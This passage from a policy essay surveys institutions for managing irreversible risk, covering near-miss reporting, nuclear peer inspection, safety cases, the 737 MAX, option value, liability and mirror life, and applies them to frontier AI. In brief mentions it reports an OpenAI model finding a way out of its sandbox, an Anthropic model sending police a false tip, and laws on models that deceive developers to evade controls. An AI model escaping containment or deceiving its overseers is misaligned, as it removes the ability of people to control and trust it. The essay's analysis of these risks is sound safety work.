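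The evidence is weaker for safety as a whole. A joint government and industry team that studies accidents and incidents says the risk of death on US airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft and instruments also improved over that period, and nobody can say exactly how much the reports contributed. The number of reports can't show whether flying is getting safer either, because people choose what to report.

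Having many near misses on record doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The safety board then searched data the FAA already had for roughly the preceding three years. It found 85 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

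### Inspection by other operators

After Three Mile Island, the owners of American reactors realised that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years, watching people work and grading the plant. INPO also circulates reports of faults, such as a stuck valve, so that other plants can watch for them.

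INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Its influence comes partly from each reactor owner's direct financial interest in how well the others maintain their plants. Since 1975, federal law has required every owner to contribute, now up to about $158m per reactor, if the cost of an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. The companies also insure one another's plants against damage through a mutual insurer, which takes INPO's grades into account. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that insurers, courts and credit-rating agencies increasingly look beyond whether an operator meets the minimum rules.

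Embarrassment matters too. At a private yearly meeting, INPO shows the companies' chief executives how their plants compare. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the effect. An executive can dismiss a regulator as ignorant of the business more easily than he can dismiss a room full of people who run reactors.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. Reactor output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to around 90% by the early 2000s. Shutdowns cost money, so companies would have tried to reduce them anyway, and the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, was imposing new rules at the same time. Still, such a large fall in shutdowns is good evidence that the plants improved.

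Peer pressure sometimes needed a regulator's support to work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a harsh letter about its management, and its top executives soon left.

Both bodies missed a worse problem at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had the stuck valve in 1977. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had suspected cracks in parts of the lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

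### Arguing that a system is safe

Surveillance and peer visits begin once a system is in use. A licensing authority can intervene earlier, by refusing permission until the developer has shown that the system is safe enough, which developers in several industries do with a safety case. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases.

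*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how engineers build such an argument for a system like an autopilot. The engineers describe the surroundings it will work in, including the people who use it and the ways its sensors fail. They list the situations that could lead to harm and set requirements to prevent them. In a civil aircraft, for example, no single fault may cause a catastrophe. Then they show that the design meets the requirements, and other people check the reasoning for flaws. The developer has to explain why the system will stay safe in situations it hasn't met, so a clean record is not enough.

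People can also write a safety case to support a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case was only about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people who prepared the safety case had started from that assumption when they should have tested it.

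According to Bloomfield and Rushby, modern aircraft have crashed because their safety requirements were wrong, usually because someone had overlooked or misjudged a hazard. They call the Boeing 737 MAX an "egregious" example. They say no crash happened because engineers failed to check properly that a system met its requirements. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time on the list of hazards, and less on whether the developer has dealt with every item on it.

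### The 737 MAX

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1m per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the two models. The MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not tell pilots that the software existed.

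On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia with 189 people aboard. A badly calibrated sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. The FAA quickly issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and Boeing started rewriting the software.

In early December 2018, FAA staff estimated what would happen if pilots had the directive but the software stayed the same. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) gives their estimate as more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, or about one crash every two years. The FAA expected a repair by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more in the meantime.

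The crash projection came from the FAA's own analysis, although Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan".

The decision may have looked reasonable at the time. The FAA's figures of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years work out to about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. If about 350 aircraft flew for the eight months until the repair, they would accumulate roughly 230 aircraft-years, which implied only a 2 or 3% chance of another crash in that time.

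That estimate assumed that 99 pilots out of 100 would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", but Boeing had not told the FAA. If one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash before July would rise to about one in five. The FAA promptly used a quantitative method, but the crucial number, the share of pilots who would respond correctly, was a guess that favoured Boeing.

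More independence would have improved that guess. Both Boeing and the FAA tended to blame the accidents on foreign pilots, and a month before the second crash the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, described the first as a "one-off". Regulators in other countries had less at stake in the aircraft's approval. China grounded it the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the FAA a day after that.

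The FAA had the legal power to ground the fleet, but the aircraft would keep flying unless somebody decided to use it. Bahrami told investigators he did not know the details of the analysis, and the House Transportation Committee could not establish which senior officials had seen it. If the rules had grounded the fleet automatically when a projection reached a certain level, a named official would have had to approve further flights. American health agencies acted much faster on six cases of clotting after vaccination, but their decision was easier because people could get other vaccines, while airlines had no spare fleet.

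Information also has to get out of the company. Many Boeing employees knew that a warning light, meant to show when two sensors disagreed, didn't work on most of the MAX fleet. Some began to prepare a notice for airlines, but Boeing never sent it. A confidential scheme like NASA's lets such employees report a problem outside the company. In 2020 Congress extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. These measures help people who already suspect a danger, but not if the company has divided the work so finely that nobody sees the whole problem.

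### AI reporting and outside evaluation in late 2026

Developers of frontier AI now have some legal duties to report failures. Since January 2026, California has required them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026.

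These rules work more like accident reporting than like NASA's scheme. Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European definition also requires actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It isn't clear that either law would cover the OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI published that episode, but a company under more pressure could keep a similar one to itself, as vaccine manufacturers did with their discarded batches.

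A duty to report also doesn't help with failures that the developer hasn't noticed. Anthropic took about two months to discover that its model had sent the police a false tip. Outsiders may notice even less. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may spend long periods using their most advanced systems internally, where regulators cannot see them.

Outside evaluation has progressed further. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, a small step towards peer inspection, and OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside groups examine its internal systems. But an AI developer usually decides what its evaluators may see. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, can walk around a nuclear plant, and a company that turned them away would have to explain why to its insurer and every other owner.

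Safety cases have also reached AI, at least in name. Bloomfield and Rushby reviewed AI companies' safety frameworks in 2024 and found no proper hazard analysis, only weak methods such as inviting people to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model. They compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI writes a safety case before major training runs, which answers part of the criticism because the company has to state its reasons in advance. Khlaaf and West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), object that AI developers have borrowed the term without its substance. In nuclear power and aviation, public authorities set the level of risk that a safety case has to meet. Nobody has agreed on such a level for AI, so the developer largely decides both what risk is acceptable and whether its system meets that standard.

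Their complaint about who sets the standard seems right, but a stricter standard wouldn't remove the technical difficulty. Engineers can list the ways a valve or a sensor fails because they have seen thousands of them fail. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the usual approach is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because developers don't know where people will use a model and can't fully explain how it works.

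Most of these institutions also need failures to happen and people to survive to learn from them. The polio investigators had to wait for children to fall ill, and many aviation rules exist because of a particular crash. Much of the current reassurance about AI depends on the models' limited ability to do harm. METR, an outside evaluation group, tentatively agreed in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Reviewers can assess a safety case before the first dangerous trial. If they find it unconvincing, they can't settle the matter by collecting more incident reports, so someone must be able to hold back the trial.

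## Institutions that slow or price the irreversible step

A regulator that can hold back a dangerous trial still has to decide when to do so, and too much caution also does harm, as the deaths from coal show. Economists began to analyse this choice in the 1970s with wild land in mind, because nobody can restore it after building on it.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a step cannot be undone and more information is expected. Claude Henry published much the same result that year. Economists call this the *option value* of waiting, or sometimes quasi-option value.

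Suppose a company can release a technology worldwide this year or next, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Starting this year earns an extra $10m. From next year on, there is an 80% chance that the technology brings $100m of benefits and a 20% chance that it does $300m of damage. Researchers will know by next year which it is.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | $30m |
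| Commit now to a release next year | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 | $20m |
| Wait, and release only if it is safe | 0.8 × 100 | $80m |

An analyst who replaces the uncertain future with its average will compare the first two rows and release now. The third row is $60m better than the second, which is the option value. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have left this value out. A bonus for speed has the same effect, because it rewards the $10m but not the $60m.

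An irreversible step can still be the better choice after counting option value. If an early start earned more than $60m, the company should release the technology now. The value of waiting also depends on how much people learn in the meantime. If a year of research had only a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous technology, waiting would be worth $50m on average. If the chance were 10%, waiting would be worth $26m, which is less than releasing now. A pause without research is therefore a poor policy.

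Sometimes the only way to get the information is to take the step. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out how much there is. This strengthens the case for some development, especially when a small trial is enough. In the earlier example, if releasing 5% of the technology would reveal everything, a trial of that size would be worth $77.5m on average, nearly as much as waiting for free information. If the trial had to cover half the market, it would be worth $55m.

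Fisher and Hanemann thought that people could usually study environmental damage without causing it, for instance by testing the medicinal properties of plants before clearing a forest. The same is true of only some technologies. SpaceX had to fly Starship to learn how it fails, but it needed only a few vehicles. American utilities also had to run large reactors to learn about them, but they didn't need to order 70 GW of them first.

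### A cap that moves with the evidence

A regulator rarely knows how fast evidence will arrive, and the developer often knows more. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a rule meant to work despite this gap, for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and revises it as evidence comes in. The developer may choose any scale up to that maximum.

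The regulator sets the cap by working out how it would expand the technology itself, using only its own information. In the 1960s, a rule like this might have let American utilities order five large reactors and then ten more once the first had run for two years without a serious fault.

The rule works because the developer is assumed to be more willing to take risks than society. Suppose a technology brings society $100m if it is good and costs $300m if it is bad, while the developer would gain the same $100m but bear only $100m of the loss. Society should expand the technology only if the chance that it is good is above 75%, but the developer will want to expand it at anything above 50%. If the developer privately learns something worrying and stops, its estimate must be below 50%, so stopping is also better for society. If the developer wants to expand too fast, the cap prevents it.

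Society therefore does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for many periods and for any way the developer might learn, and also prove that no other rule has a better worst case. They show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the cap is the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway.

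This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection that regulators know less than firms. If the developer correctly puts the chance that a technology is good at 95% and the regulator puts it at 60%, the cap holds back something useful. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't limit how often that happens. The regulator also has to know how much society would gain or lose at each scale. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier new technologies, which were often regulated badly.

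The model has one developer, and its scale can never fall. If the developer is more cautious than society, perhaps because most of the benefits go to other people, the cap does not speed it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where to set the cap, who should decide and how to enforce it. They do not call for an immediate brake on AI. Writing in June 2026, they thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models looked premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from stronger models without significant harm.

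### How slowly to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) quantify a similar problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology could spread to every sector of the economy but may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to give it up. People learn whether it has such uses only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

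In the paper's example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage in each sector is one to five times the sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

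In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology can do more harm. Faster growth also makes distant benefits so large that a few years' delay sacrifices little by comparison. The slower spread mainly applies to the later stages of adoption. By their formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about nine years, compared with about 18 for the slower-growing one.

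Firms will adopt a technology too early if they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. One remedy is a tax equal to the expected damage to others. For example, a disaster in one sector might cause damage worth five times the sector's output, of which the firm would bear two-fifths. With the lower growth rate, the formula gives a tax of about 107% of the sector's output at the start, which amounts to a ban, and about 18% after 40 years without a disaster. If a regulator can't set a separate tax for each sector, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

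These figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that nobody knows the true inputs. They also assume that using a technology teaches people nothing about its dangers. Gans (2024) studies the case where people learn about harms by adopting the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. OpenAI and its critics have a similar disagreement, since OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on learning from use.

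### Moving computing power into safety research

A regulator could also change how a developer uses its time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among three uses: making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. In the model, some of the danger builds up while the company works at a given level of capability, and some comes with each increase in capability. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger from then on.

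Most of the inputs are assumptions or judgements. Several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time from automated coding to AI that outdoes the best experts | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case | AI Futures Project for 75%; Gan's lower case for 25% |
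| Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause at the start | 40%, or 10% in the milder case | AI Futures Project's judgement, which Gan interprets as a pause |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Illustrative, and close to Anthropic's recent spending |
| Initial division of computing power | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% of the total over the 18 months | Gan's choice |

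Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case. Accumulated risk falls by about half in both cases. Halving capability research's share of computing power delays the endpoint by only about four months, because progress depends on the square root of the computing power used and total computing power keeps growing.

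Gan mainly asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research, and the answer is sensitive to the inputs. By Anthropic's own accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, slowing capability research is the better option in the model.

Gan's model assumes that safety research works, with its productivity set so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The fall from 75% to 51% is therefore not evidence that the research is effective. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months of development. If the danger continues, one of the fixed plans leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model is more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety than for predicting what any of them would achieve.

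No regulator today requires AI companies to reserve a share of their computing power for safety research. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord contains no such requirement. An auditor would find one hard to enforce, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

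### Liability and insurance

Caps and quotas require a regulator to choose a number. Strict liability lets the firm choose, using whatever it knows, but liability deters much less when an accident would bankrupt the firm.

Compulsory insurance can restore part of the incentive. The firm in the earlier example had $10bn, stood to gain $10m from a step and had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1tn loss. Suppose the law required it to buy $100bn of cover before taking the step. A fair premium would be $10m, equal to the whole gain. The $2m safety device that cuts the risk by 90% would lower the premium by $9m, so the firm would have a reason to buy the device. An insurer would also have a reason to check that it worked.

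But somebody must be able to pay the $100bn, and the insurer must be able to estimate the odds. If it has only the firm's clean record to go on, the rule of three limits what it can infer, as it does for everyone else. Underestimating the odds lets the firm take the risk for too small a premium, while overestimating them can make insurance expensive enough to shut down a useful business.

Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the United States has required reactor owners to carry insurance and has capped liability for nuclear accidents. The cap was initially $560m per accident, with the government covering $500m. Today each site carries $500m of private insurance, and contributions from the owners of all 94 or so reactors bring the total to roughly $15bn. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190bn. Victims of an American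 accident on that scale would depend on Congress for most of their compensation.

The liability cap makes reactors cheaper to own than if owners paid for all the harm they might cause, but the shared fund can pay victims more than many utilities could on their own. The fund does little to reward care directly, because a careful owner contributes as much per reactor as the one that caused the accident. Insurance premiums and the prospect of losing the plant give owners stronger incentives to be careful.

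Neither liability nor insurance works after a disaster that leaves nobody to sue or collect, so the payment has to come earlier. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it had taken while it could still change course. This works only if the smaller harm happens first and a court can judge how easily the larger one could have happened.

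### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers sometimes price events that have never occurred. For a US government terrorism insurance programme, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11am on a Tuesday. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind was blowing from the southwest. The estimates covered damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers.

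Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this regularly for frontier AI to find dangers that nobody has listed. One group would write detailed accounts of possible disasters, including the points at which someone could have prevented them. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each disaster was and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, and the cycle would start again.

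Requiring someone to explain in writing how the test might harm the islanders could have helped before Castle Bravo. The writer would have had to consider either a bigger explosion than expected or a change in the wind, and both were worth checking. Neither this exercise nor a stricter safety review is likely to have helped with CFCs.

Pricing is the harder part. Underwriters know what the buildings in Atlanta are worth and how many people work in them, but they have no comparable figures for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Detailed stories can also mislead, because each extra detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the story writers independent of the underwriters, and they expect the process to reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency. Even rough estimates could help a regulator decide which dangers to examine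 more closely, but they seem too unreliable to set a premium that a company's survival depends on.

### Mirror life

The best policy for a few experiments may be never to run them. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one. Proteins are made from left-handed amino acids, and DNA twists to the right. In *mirror life*, such as a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would take the opposite form.

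In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to detect mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also be unable to attack them. If mirror bacteria escaped and could find enough food, they might infect people, animals and plants, and nobody could reverse the release.

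*Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay published the same day, reports that the scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even in the most secure laboratory, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. Several of them had been working towards mirror life. Like most scientists who had considered the question, they had assumed that mirror organisms would hardly interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless.

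Others have since made commitments or recommendations:

- A statement signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
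- Two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said that they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias.

None of these would stop a laboratory with other funding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at a British think tank, told The Biologist that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

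Some scientists think the warning was one-sided. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), a critic named Perrin thought it included too little on how the immune system might respond and the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the report behind the warning, replied that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed because an accident could devastate the whole world.

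Scientists can investigate Perrin's objection without building a bacterium. They can chemically synthesize individual mirror molecules and see how immune cells respond, or test which drugs would still work. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, the information doesn't depend on taking the irreversible step, so the case for waiting is unusually strong. Waiting also gives up little, since a living mirror bacterium would bring few benefits that people couldn't get more safely from mirror molecules.

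The dispute in 2026 is mostly about where research should stop. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and few people want to ban them. The difficult cases are tools that would help make such drugs but would also bring a mirror organism closer. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

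There is still time to decide. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. But it adds that a group of experts warned in late 2025 that other research might make this possible sooner. The essay published with the original warning estimated that it would take decades, but noted that this estimate did not account for AI speeding up biology.

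Scientists found it fairly easy to agree on mirror bacteria because the field was small, had little funding and offered no large reward for finishing first, none of which is true of frontier AI.

### The cost of delay

People who need a technology now can die if it is delayed. About 60 million people die each year, so if a technology would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the technology killing everyone by more than about 1 in 13,000. If the technology would prevent 20% of deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 1 in 670.

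The same delay is much harder to justify for a smaller disaster. To make up for 600,000 deaths, it would have to lower the chance of an accident that kills a million people by 60 percentage points. So a long delay may be reasonable for a technology that could end human life and unreasonable for one that could cause a terrible but limited accident. This calculation counts only people alive now, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution about extinction. Either way, the delay has to reduce the risk, and that depends on what people learn or repair in the meantime.

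### Rivals who ignore the rule

A cap on only one developer can make everyone less safe. Suppose two developers are equally likely to finish first, and the chance of disaster is 2% if the careful one wins and 10% if the careless one does. The overall risk is 6%. A cap on the careful developer alone might halve its risk to 1% but reduce its chance of winning to 25%, which would raise the overall risk to 7.75%. If the same cap applied to both developers and brought each one's risk down to 1%, the overall risk would be 1%.

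Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't cover competition between developers because it assumes only one. Gan represents a rival as a 12-month limit on delay, but the rival never reacts. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, conclude that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology.

The practical answer is to apply a rule to every developer that could plausibly win the race, and to check that they comply. Inspectors can look for large training runs because these need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. If some developers stay outside the agreement, the others can still adopt measures that hardly slow them down, and if they have a large lead, they can adopt measures that slow them more. Compulsory insurance has a similar gap, because a developer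 may move to a country that doesn't require it.

### When going faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise a more basic objection to slowing down, which is that standing still can prolong a danger. They point out that returning the world to 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an economic reason to expect safety to improve. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in many countries. Faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner. This depends on governments responding sensibly to greater wealth, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could reverse the result.

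How fast to go depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose a society needs 50 years at its current pace to reach safety and runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year until then, or about 5% in total. Its experiments add another 1% in total at the current pace. If rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, so that this part doubles when the pace does, the total risk at s times the current pace is about

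(5/s + s)%.

At the current pace this total is 6%, at double the pace 4.5%, and at four times the pace 5.25%. The safest pace is about 2.2 times the current one. But if the yearly risk is only 0.01%, the total becomes (0.5/s + s)%, and the safest pace is about 0.7 times the current one. So even if the safest growth rate is above zero, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner typically find, it may still be lower than today's.

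Their result also requires all technologies to speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates. If the technology grows with the square root of time, the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero.

So their argument is stronger against slowing all of science than against delaying one dangerous part of it. They say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the overall pace of research. Forgoing mirror bacteria fits that advice, since it delays almost nothing that would make people safer. Capping frontier AI is a harder case, because more capable models could speed up defences as well as dangers. A cap on the riskiest training runs would preserve some of that benefit if researchers could keep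 using existing models to develop vaccines and test safety measures.
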